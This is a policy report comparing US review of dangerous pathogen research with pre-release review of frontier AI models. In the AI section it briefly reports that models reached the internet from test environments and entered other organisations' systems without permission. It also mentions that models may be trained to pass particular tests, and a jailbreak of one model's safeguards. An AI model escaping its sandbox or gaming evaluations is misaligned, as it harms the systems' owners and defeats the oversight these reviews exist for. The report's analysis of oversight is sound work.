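# Lessons from US Gain-of-Function Research Review for Approving Frontier AI Releases

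## How the United States has reviewed dangerous pathogen research since 2012

Gain-of-function research is laboratory work that gives an organism a new or stronger trait. Most of it is routine biology, but a small part could make viruses and other microbes more dangerous to people. Since 2012, the United States government has used several successive systems to review this riskier work, mainly by having officials examine proposed experiments and decide whether the government may fund them and on what conditions. Governments and AI companies are now working out how outsiders should examine the most capable AI models before release. They face many of the same tasks, such as deciding which cases need review and finding reviewers with no stake in the outcome.

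The National Institutes of Health (NIH), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), funded most of the disputed experiments, largely through its infectious-disease institute, NIAID. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issues the government-wide policies, and a federal committee, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), advises on them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress.

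| Date | Step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Dual-use policy for federal agencies | Agencies check the research they fund against a list of agents and experiment types |
| September 2014 | Dual-use policy for institutions | Universities and laboratories set up their own review committees |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | Federal money stops for selected influenza, SARS and MERS experiments |
| January 2017 | OSTP guidance | Departments learn what a review must contain before funding can resume |
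| December 2017 | P3CO framework | HHS reviews proposals case by case |
| May 2024 | Unified policy | Merges the earlier policies, with a start date of May 6, 2025 |
| May 5, 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Orders a replacement policy and a suspension of funding |
| July 20, 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | Bans one category of research and creates a single federal review body |

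### What the research is, and why people dispute it

The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) defines gain of function as any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. Such mutations occur naturally all the time. Influenza viruses, for example, mutate as they copy themselves, which is one reason people catch flu repeatedly. Researchers induce mutations to learn which ones would let a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. In 2016 the NSABB proposed a narrower term, "gain-of-function research of concern", for the few experiments that might produce a pathogen with pandemic potential, meaning one that is highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans.

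A gain-of-function experiment can also be dual-use research of concern (DURC), which is legitimate life-science research whose results, products or methods someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. Publishing a method can be enough to raise this concern. In 2001, for instance, researchers made a strain of mousepox, a disease of mice, that could defeat vaccines and existing immunity, and critics feared that terrorists might apply the same technique to smallpox. The gain-of-function debate adds the fear that a modified pathogen could accidentally infect a laboratory worker and spread to others.

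Dangerous pathogen research became a public policy issue in 2011 and 2012, during a dispute over whether journals should publish two NIH-funded studies of H5N1 bird flu. The researchers had altered the virus until it passed through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans because their respiratory systems are similar. H5N1 had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it. Almost all of them had caught it from birds, and the virus did not spread easily from person to person.

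Experts still disagree about what such experiments have achieved. For GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), auditors searched literature published from 2019 to 2024 and found 11 relevant pieces, seven of them commentaries. They also reviewed seven policy documents and reports on biosecurity and interviewed eight experts. GAO chose the experts partly for their range of views and did not treat them as a sample of the field, so its counts of their views show where people disagree but not how many scientists hold each view.

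Seven of the eight experts agreed that the research had advanced scientific knowledge, though one of the seven called the advances incremental. Six of the sources gave examples of what the research had taught about how pathogens infect, spread and cause disease. The ferret studies identified types of mutation that could let H5N1 evolve into an airborne virus. Work published in 2013 and 2015 showed that certain coronaviruses from horseshoe bats could infect human cells, which raised the possibility, several years before COVID-19, that they could jump between species.

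The experts split four to four on whether the research had helped produce vaccines and treatments. One who thought it had helped told the auditors that researchers had used these methods to grow the COVID-19 virus quickly in cell culture and test a vaccine against it. One who disagreed said that developers build vaccines against threats found in nature, and that nobody knows whether a dangerous mutation made in a laboratory will ever appear outside one. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a benefit, and both sides can be right about the same experiment. Defenders include knowledge that vaccine developers draw on later, while critics count only direct contributions. According to one article in GAO's review, the bird-flu and bat-coronavirus studies had not led directly to any countermeasure approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

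GAO found broad agreement that the research carries risks of accident, theft or misuse, and seven of the eight experts concurred. The eighth thought people overstate the risks because they distrust scientists and health officials. None of the written sources identified an illness or outbreak that had definitely come from this kind of research. One expert was convinced that it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic, while another thought a laboratory accident was possible and a natural origin also plausible. There is little data that might narrow the dispute. According to the Congressional Research Service, laboratories report incidents under different rules depending on the pathogen and the funder, some incidents are recorded only within the institution, and no single repository collects those reported externally.

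Critics also argue that safer methods, such as computer modeling or work with weakened viruses, could answer the same questions. Proponents reply that only a gain-of-function experiment can prove that a natural virus can acquire pandemic potential, while other methods can only suggest it. Every review system described here has had to make decisions while this disagreement remained unresolved.

### The dual-use policies of 2012 and 2014

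Under the first regime, the dual-use policies covered projects that used one of 15 listed agents and toxins, such as the Ebola virus, in one of seven listed types of experiment. These were experiments that would make the agent more harmful; defeat immunity or a vaccine; make the agent resistant to drugs or help it escape detection; make it more stable or transmissible; change the hosts or tissues it infects; make a host population more susceptible; or recreate an extinct agent. Projects that met both conditions were then judged on whether someone could reasonably expect their results to be directly misusable, with serious consequences.

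The 2012 policy made the federal agencies that fund research responsible for asking these questions. The 2014 policy extended that responsibility to the institutions that carry out the research. Any institution that received federal life-science funding and worked with the 15 agents had to set up an institutional review entity, which could be its existing biosafety committee. If the committee found dual-use research of concern, a risk mitigation plan followed. According to GAO, plans for research inside federal agencies might change the design of the experiment, add safety or security measures, or require tests of whether existing drugs and vaccines still worked against the modified agent.

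NIH officials told GAO that the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects involving the listed agents each year from December 2017 to June 2024.

These policies operated alongside older rules that remain in place. The Federal Select Agent Program, which rests on a 2002 statute, requires laboratories and individuals to register before they handle certain pathogens and toxins, whoever pays for the work. A biosafety manual from NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets out four levels of containment, and the *NIH Guidelines* govern work with recombinant and synthetic genetic material at institutions that receive NIH funding for such work. These rules mostly concern the safe handling of pathogens, and none was designed to settle whether the government should fund an experiment that makes a pathogen more dangerous.

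### The funding pause and the P3CO framework

In October 2014 OSTP paused federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. Its reasons included the H5N1 dispute and a series of safety lapses in government laboratories that were unrelated to gain-of-function work. NIAID sent 18 letters to 14 institutions identifying projects and contracts that it believed the pause covered.

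The pause was meant to allow time for deliberation. NIH commissioned an independent study of risks and benefits, the NSABB made its recommendations in 2016, and in January 2017 OSTP issued guidance to departments on what an acceptable review process should include. Any department that adopted such a process could fund the research again. HHS adopted its own, the framework for Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO), in December 2017. According to the Congressional Research Service, no other agency developed a process under the 2017 guidance.

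P3CO covered a much smaller class of work than the dual-use policies. It applied to proposals that officials reasonably anticipated would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen (ePPP). A potential pandemic pathogen is one likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause significant illness and death. It becomes "enhanced" when laboratory work increases its transmissibility or virulence.

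When a university sought NIH funding, its own biosafety committee or review entity had to approve the work. NIH officials told GAO that they would not fund a proposal without that approval. At NIH, scientists from the same field scored the proposal for merit, looked for hazards, and judged whether the training, protocols and containment were adequate. These peer reviewers could recommend against funding if the work might endanger the public. NIH staff then went through a safety checklist for the proposals that the reviewers had recommended.

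A committee within NIAID then decided whether anyone outside NIH would look at the case. It examined proposals involving potential pandemic pathogens that the institute was considering for funding, and determined which needed review by the department. If a proposal needed that review, the applicants could proceed to it, modify or remove the experiments that triggered it, or submit a new proposal.

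Proposals that went forward were referred to HHS with a risk-benefit analysis and a risk mitigation plan. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), an HHS agency outside NIH, coordinated the departmental review group. The group weighed risks against benefits, checked the mitigation plan and considered whether a safer method could answer the same question. It could find the work acceptable, acceptable with changes, or unacceptable. NIAID then decided whether to fund the work and wrote any required changes into the terms of the award.

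The departmental group could therefore judge only what the funder sent it, and ASPR's *Research Reviews* lists just four projects over the framework's entire life. The number may be low because the field is very small, because only a narrow set of proposals qualified for referral, or because applicants dropped the risky experiments to avoid the review. HHS did not publish how many proposals applicants withdrew after referral.

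### The 2024 policy and the order that halted it

In May 2024, OSTP tried to unify the two tracks with a policy that put dual-use research and pandemic pathogens in one process, as separate categories.

Category 1 of the 2024 policy was dual-use research of concern. Its list grew from the 15 pathogens and toxins named in earlier policies to include every one in the Federal Select Agent Program. The institution and the funding agency would share oversight. Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and added a review by the funding agency's parent department. Its definition was broader than P3CO's and included experiments that disrupt existing immunity as well as those that raise transmissibility or virulence. It also applied to dangerous results from any starting organism, even a harmless one, whereas P3CO applied only if the pathogen being enhanced was already a likely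 pandemic threat.

The 2024 policy was to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed OSTP to revise or replace the policy within 120 days and ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Two months later, the Congressional Research Service (2025) still found it unclear whether the older policies governed research that the 2024 policy would have covered. OSTP approved the replacement on July 20, 2026, more than ten months after the deadline in early September 2025.

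During that interval, the suspension served in place of a policy. According to the University of Maine's summary of NIH's June 2025 notice, NIH would terminate support for projects that met the definition if foreign entities conducted them in countries of concern or in countries without adequate oversight. It would suspend support for all other projects that met the definition, at least until the new policy was in operation. NIH also required all holders of its awards to review their ongoing research for work that met the definition.

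The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), puts the number of suspended projects at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis. That share is surprising for a measure prompted by fears of pandemic viruses, since tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The figure comes from a republished magazine article, not NIH, so it warrants some caution.

### The policy of July 2026

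The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which the White House released on July 28, replaced the 2024 policy, the dual-use policies of 2012 and 2014, and the 2017 OSTP guidance on which P3CO was based. In a statement on the *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

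The policy drops the list of agents and keeps the seven experiment types from the dual-use policies, almost word for word, as seven outcomes. Research with any biological agent is dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research if it meets two tests:

- It seeks or achieves one of the seven outcomes, or carries a substantial risk of one.
- It could have "significant negative societal consequences", for example an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or serious damage to agriculture.

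The ban on federal funding includes the creation of mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. It generally does not cover purely computational work.

A second category, "potential DGOF" research, covers work that could lead to one of the same outcomes, with the same kind of consequences. Agencies may fund it after review by a new independent third-party body, the ITPRB, which serves the whole government. Under P3CO, the HHS group could approve making an enhanced pathogen if the benefits justified it and the safeguards were good enough. The ITPRB must instead ensure that a project does not meet the definition of DGOF research, and the risk mitigation plan must change the experiments so that none of them meets it.

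Responsibility passes along a chain of four:

1. The researcher decides, before applying, whether a project is or might be DGOF research and signs an attestation to that effect. If it might be, the researcher and the institution's review entity prepare an initial risk-benefit analysis.
2. The institution maintains that review entity, with at least five members who have relevant expertise and no conflict of interest in the work under review. A designated official certifies that each application is accurate.
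3. The funding agency checks the attestations on proposals it is considering and looks for cases that researchers and institutions have missed. For potential DGOF research it requests a full risk-benefit assessment and a mitigation plan, which go to the ITPRB.
4. The ITPRB, a mix of officials and outside specialists, sends the agency a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable. Expedited reviews, for declared emergencies and matters critical to national security, should take no more than 30 days.

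The agency then makes the funding decision, as it did under P3CO. NIAID's committee used to identify the cases that needed outside review, but that step now begins with the researcher.

The policy also bars agencies from funding life-science research in countries of concern or by foreign institutions and individuals of concern. Agencies must assess the quality of oversight before funding risky research in other countries.

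Even Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long advocated tighter oversight, told reporters that the policy might prove too loose or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the banned categories are broad enough to hinder the response to future outbreaks, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service.

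### What is in force in December 2026

The prohibition is in effect, and the older policies no longer apply. Most of the review bodies and guidance needed to distinguish banned research from permissible research are not yet in place. The policy gives agencies 90 days, until October 18, 2026, to establish the ITPRB and 120 days, until November 17, to issue guidance to research institutions. The institutions have 180 days, until January 16, 2027, to set up their review entities and name a responsible official. Another passage gives departments 180 days to issue their own implementation guidance, so the timetable is looser than the November date suggests.

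The October deadline appears to have passed without a review body. In early December 2026, ASPR's page on research reviews still described the ITPRB as a body that "will be administered" through a federally funded research and development center (an organization that a university, nonprofit or company runs under government contract), with further details to follow. No agency appears to have announced the body's members, charter or first case.

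That delay directly affects laboratories. Executive Order 14292 suspends funding until both the agencies' implementation guidance and the new review mechanisms are in place. Projects that NIH flagged in 2025 therefore remain suspended, as Cobb (2026) noted in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, written for a federation of biological societies. The expedited route also runs through the ITPRB, so it does not avoid the delay.

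Two other changes are pending. An interagency working group is to explore how the government might reach privately funded research, which the ban does not cover. OSTP acknowledges that stopping all such work would require new legislation. NIH (2026) has proposed a biosafety policy that would replace the *NIH Guidelines* and extend them from recombinant and synthetic genetic material to all biohazards. Public comment on the draft closed on October 19.

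## How frontier AI models are reviewed before release, and where the comparison holds

The United States has no AI equivalent of the P3CO framework. As of December 2026, outsiders examine frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) under three arrangements, all of which depend on developers' cooperation. A June 2026 executive order invites companies to let the government test their models before release. A small unit of the Commerce Department tests models under its own agreements with developers. In September, six companies signed an accord promising to set up internal safety checks and hire outside auditors.

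### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose skill at hacking alarmed officials. The company gave access only to a small group of trusted partners, such as large technology companies and banks, then added another 150 organizations in early June (Fortune, 2026). On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

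The order directs several agencies to build a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, consults other officials and then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Because the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the definition unless it was also good at hacking.

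The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies as covered. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days therefore end when the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

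Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models.

### What is known of the August framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date. The text was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It remained unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) listed in *The Many Open Questions* what outsiders could not tell about the framework, including which models it covers.

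Most of the public detail comes from unnamed people who described White House briefings to the news site Axios. Axios reported in *Scoop* that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. The developer of a closed-source model keeps the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, to itself. The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download.

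The same people told Axios that various administration officials will take part in each review, with no single office in charge. During the 30 days, the models will be kept in high-security environments that limit which employees can use them and log their use in detail. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Many companies with less advanced systems will probably not take part.

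### The role of CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has the most experience of this work in the US government outside the intelligence agencies. In May 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with reduced or no safeguards so that evaluators can see a model's full capabilities. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

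CAISI has this access but no authority. Neither federal agencies nor AI companies are legally required to act on its findings, as the news site Transformer pointed out in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI has about $15 million in funding this year, a third of it from a government loan. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff.

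The center's position also weakened during 2026. In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House asking it to let the center keep publishing its research, after reports that officials had told the center to stop (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). By November the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's leaders to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026, carried by ABC News). Some critics fear political interference with its findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money.

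### The Accord and its deadlines

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers of control. The Accord gave no dates for these layers. The White House announced the first dates on December 3, after its AI task force met the companies.

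| Layer | What the Accord asks of each company | What the companies agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Announce a roadmap by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
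| External auditor | Independently assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The last commitment is softer than the others because the White House said the companies "will aim to have" a board committee meet, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) also notes that the companies have no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

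The Accord covers more than the executive order does. It includes biological and chemical risks as well as cyber risks, and it applies during training, months before any release. But its auditors assess only whether a company's controls work, not whether a particular model is safe enough to release. Each company hires its own auditor, and the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

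### Review and approval

Pre-deployment review means outsiders examine a model before its release, while approval means the release depends on their consent. The order, CAISI's agreements and the Accord all provide for review, but none gives any US body the power to refuse a release. A company that got a bad result from the NSA, CAISI or its own auditor could still release the model.

The pathogen systems were never licensing regimes either, at least for the research in dispute. Under P3CO, a scientist who lost a grant was free to look for private money, but a project could lose its federal funding after an adverse review. The AI arrangements attach no consequence to an adverse finding.

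In June 2026, though, the government stopped two models by other means. Ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before exporting or transferring Mythos or a related model, Fable. The requirement covered transfers to any foreign person anywhere, even an Anthropic employee, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

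Anthropic understood the government's worry to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had seen exposed only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The government did not publish its reasons at the time, so this account is Anthropic's alone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The Commerce Department had often used the same power to restrict chip sales to China, but never so broadly. It lifted the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

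On June 26, while the directive was still in force, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, explaining that the government had asked it to. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events turned a voluntary program into a licensing regime in practice, because every developer now knows what the government can do to a company that refuses a request. The Foundation for American Innovation had reached a similar view in June, and its *What Should Be Done* (2026) added that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission.

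These critics are right that two companies held back models because the government wanted them to. But both cases came before the August framework, and neither followed the process that the order describes. In June, the United States had the power to halt a release but no procedure for deciding when to use it. P3CO, despite its faults, had written criteria and a named body to apply them. Anthropic itself favors giving the government the power to block unsafe deployments, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

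### Seven features compared

The pathogen regimes are a useful guide only where reviewing pathogen research resembles reviewing AI models. The table compares the two tasks on seven features and shows how each difference affects AI model review.

| Feature | Pathogen research | Frontier AI models | Effect on the AI task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of leverage | Federal grants, which an agency can withhold | Private money; the government has contracts and export controls | Harder |
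| Number of cases | Four projects reached the health department under P3CO | A few developers with frequent releases | Easier |
| Stage of review | A proposal on paper | A finished model that reviewers can test repeatedly | Easier to judge, though the hazard already exists |
| Reversibility | Nobody can recall an escaped virus or a published method | A developer can switch off hosted access but cannot recall published weights | Easier for hosted models only |
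| Expert pool | Small, and drawn from the field under review | Small, with much of the talent trained at the developers | Harder |
| Commercial stakes | Mostly grants and careers | Revenue and market position | Harder |
| What must stay secret | Mainly methods that others could misuse | Tests, weights, trade secrets and unrepaired software flaws | Harder |

Scientists sign attestations and universities set up review committees because they want federal money, but AI developers raise their money from investors and customers. The closest substitute for a grant is a government contract. *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"* (Fist, Depp and Withers, 2023), from the Center for a New American Security, recommended that the government make good safety practices a condition of doing business with AI and cloud companies. However, a developer can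 turn down a contract and still release its model to everyone else. Pathogen policy has a smaller gap of the same kind, because the 2026 funding ban does not cover privately funded laboratories. Private funding is the norm in AI, so a review system that relied on public money, as pathogen review does, would miss most of what it was meant to catch.

**Number of cases.** CAISI had completed 40 or more evaluations by May, ten times the number of projects that the health department reviewed in the whole life of P3CO. That is still few enough for reviewers to look at every model near the frontier, so they don't need a filter like NIAID's internal committee. Few cases also means few applicants. The reviewers know them all well, and the applicants compete directly with one another, so delaying one company's model helps the others. This was seldom a serious concern with bird-flu experiments.

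P3CO reviewers had to predict what an experiment would produce, whereas AI reviewers can find out, at least in part, by running the model. They can repeat a test, vary it and remove the safeguards. According to Anthropic, the US government, the British institute, private organizations and its own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's protections before its launch. Testing a model is better than judging a proposal, but it reveals only what the testers manage to draw out. Fist and colleagues warned that developers may train a model to pass particular tests, deliberately or by accident. They also noted that anyone who downloads a model can cheaply retrain it and give it dangerous abilities it did not have before.

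Reviewing at this later stage also has a drawback. If the government refuses to fund an experiment and nobody else pays for it, the pathogen is never created. A finished AI model already exists when the review begins, so someone could steal it or the developer could misuse it. It may also cause harm during testing. Mascellino recounted that by late September 2026 Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents. A review in the month before release comes too late for these risks. The Accord's controls on training are meant to address them, but that depends on the companies carrying out the controls.

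**Reversibility.** Most people use frontier models as a hosted service, sending requests to computers that the developer controls. Anthropic's response to the June letter showed that a company could withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of people on short notice. Reviewers of hosted models can therefore make provisional decisions, starting with a small group of trusted users and widening access if nothing goes wrong. Fist and colleagues recommended this staged approach in 2023. Pathogen reviewers never had the option of withdrawal, though it does not undo harm that has already happened and it hurts customers who have come to depend on the model.

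Once people have copied a model's published weights, the developer can no longer monitor use, refuse requests or shut the model off. Releasing weights is therefore more like publishing the mousepox and H5N1 papers, which could not be undone. By this reasoning, open models need review before release more than hosted models, which the developer can withdraw, yet the August framework reportedly leaves open models out.

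**Expert pool.** In both fields, few people understand the work well enough to judge it, and many of them have ties to the people they would judge. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety at CAISI, used to work at OpenAI. In April the White House removed the center's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The publication Transformer attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. A government that rules out everyone who has worked at a leading developer will have trouble finding people who know how these models behave.

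To get around the shortage, the Federation of American Scientists suggests in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, serve as assessors. It objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, and that no outsider can catch mistakes. The centers already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. The government has chosen the same kind of organization to administer the ITPRB, but that arrangement has no track record yet.

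**Commercial stakes.** A scientist who fails a pathogen review loses a project, while an AI company that must wait a month may lose customers to a rival, so the company has good reason to fight the reviewers and the means to do it. The draft of Executive Order 14409 that the White House shelved in May would have allowed up to 90 days of government access, and the version signed in June allowed 30. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House called off the May signing after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and former White House AI adviser David Sacks pressed against the order. This shows how early pressure on a review process can begin, though it does not prove that lobbying shortened the window.

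High stakes also give the government leverage over the companies. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that if a developer needs White House approval to earn revenue, an administration can extract concessions unrelated to safety, including limits on what models may express. Pathogen reviewers had less leverage, since withholding a grant rarely threatens an institution's survival.

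**Secrecy.** In pathogen research, the main danger of disclosure is that a method might help someone do harm. AI reviewers must also protect unreleased products worth a great deal to competitors, and details of unrepaired software flaws that a model good at hacking may find. Fist and colleagues recommended keeping some details of some evaluations non-public, because a developer that knows the test questions can train a model to answer them. That is a much weaker reason to withhold the rules of the review itself, which the White House has also kept secret despite its critics' objections.

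### Arguments over which field to copy

Fist and colleagues cited the dual-use research policies as evidence that the government already weighs the benefits of science against its security risks. But they noted that those policies, and the related controls on toxic agents, generally dealt with tools designed for biology or chemistry, while a general-purpose AI model can acquire dangerous knowledge of either field without being designed to. The July 2026 pathogen policy has not closed this gap, because its funding ban generally excludes purely computational work. The three researchers thought AI risk was closer to cybersecurity, where organizations expect determined adversaries and prepare to respond to incidents, but they still wanted Congress to create a regulator with power to enforce minimum standards.

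Drug regulation is the comparison that has had the most political attention. Before the May draft, some administration officials publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI". The comparison appeals to people who want AI companies to prove safety before they sell, as drug makers must. Trump made the opposing case when he shelved the draft, saying he did not want a "blocker" in the way of the US lead over China. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought even the voluntary order went too far, because open-ended orders give officials ways to control other aspects of AI, including content. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order did almost nothing to protect Americans.

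Drug approval is also hard to copy in practice. A company seeking approval for a drug names the disease, the dose and the patients, and a clinical trial can test that claim. A general-purpose AI model has no such defined use. Reviewers can test it for a few severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, but they cannot certify it as safe for every use.

Regulators could require permission to train a frontier AI model, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has traditionally required a permit to build a reactor and a second license to run it. But they would have to predict the model's capabilities before it was trained. In 2023, Fist and colleagues knew of no reliable way to tell from a model's design, data and planned computing power whether it would have a given dangerous capability. They suggested that a regulator could use computing power as a rough threshold, but that better training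 methods would keep lowering the amount a dangerous model needs.

Car safety may be the closest match to what the United States has tried, although it gets less attention in this debate. The Associated Press report on CAISI drew a comparison with federal crash tests, in which government researchers analyze the results, share them with the public and set national standards. American carmakers certify their own vehicles and do not need approval for each new model. Crash testing is thus outside review without approval, and it influences manufacturers partly because buyers can see the results. CAISI worked somewhat like this when it published its evaluations. Without publication, its evaluations still inform the government and the developers, but customers and investors don't see results that might lead them to demand a safer product.

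## Deciding which projects and models must be reviewed

Under P3CO, reviewers could judge only the cases that funding agencies chose to refer. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit of the framework, concluded that HHS could not be sure the agencies were referring everything they should. Which projects got reviewed therefore depended largely on how the rules described a case that needed referral, what they exempted, and who had to apply them.

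### The P3CO trigger and its exemptions

HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research Involving Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2017) required agencies to refer any proposal "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. A pathogen met the definition of a potential pandemic pathogen only if it was likely highly transmissible, likely to spread uncontrollably, likely highly virulent, and likely to cause significant illness or death. Officials therefore had to forecast what an experiment would produce and how that product would behave in humans, but the framework did not specify how probable any of these outcomes had to be.

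One expert told GAO that some readers could take "reasonably anticipated" to mean more likely than not, and others to mean certain. An experiment with a 30 percent chance of producing a pandemic virus would not require review under either reading. The framework referred officials to examples in a 2016 NSABB report, but GAO found that these only repeated the definition.

Officials at HHS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told GAO that the wording left room for subjective judgment and that more clarity would help, but NIH officials called the criteria well defined. Yet NIAID had written its own guidance on when to refer a proposal, advising staff to err on the side of inclusion. GAO took this as a sign that the framework was not clear enough and recommended that HHS write down a standard for "reasonably anticipated". HHS had not done so by December 2025, according to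 GAO.

The framework also exempted surveillance, such as sampling and sequencing viruses, and the development and production of vaccines, which can involve making strains that grow quickly. Its definition excluded naturally occurring pathogens too. Because the definition was based on spread and illness in humans, a newly found virus with no record of infecting people could fall outside it. NIH treated the bat coronaviruses in a grant to the EcoHealth Alliance this way.

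In January 2023, two NSABB working groups proposed broader criteria for deciding which projects need review (NSABB, 2023). They worried that officials looking for pathogens that were both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent would overlook other pandemic threats. They also wanted to end the blanket exemptions, because they thought reviewers should judge an experiment by the pathogen it might produce, not by its method or purpose. The table compares their proposal with the rules before and after it.

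| | P3CO (2017) | NSABB proposal (2023) | Policy of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Highly transmissible and highly virulent | Moderately or highly transmissible, virulent, or both, and a severe threat to public health or national security | One of seven outcomes, with possible significant negative societal consequences |
| Probability | "Reasonably anticipated" | "Reasonably anticipated" | For potential DGOF research, the outcome "could potentially" result |
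| Surveillance and vaccine work | Exempt | Covered, with an urgent review route | No named exemption; expedited review for emergencies and national security |
| Who flags a case | Funding agency | Researcher and institution, then the agency | Researcher and institution attest; the agency checks |
| Privately funded work | Not covered | Covered | Not banned, but institutions with federal life-science funding must assess and report it |

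At the board's public meeting, virologist Jeremy Kamil urged great caution about ending the surveillance exemption. He argued that the largest new viral threats come from nature, so anything that slows the search for new variants does harm, according to NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2023). Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, welcomed the focus on the end state of the work. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because sampling and sequencing leave a virus unchanged and a test based on results would seldom subject them to review. The hard cases are those in which a laboratory alters a new variant during an outbreak to learn what its mutations do. Whether to require review in those cases depends on how fast the urgent review route is.

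### Four referrals and 200 to 300 projects a year

The four referrals under P3CO and the 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that NIH supported involving agents on the dual-use list count different things. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that almost all dangerous work went unreviewed by the department.

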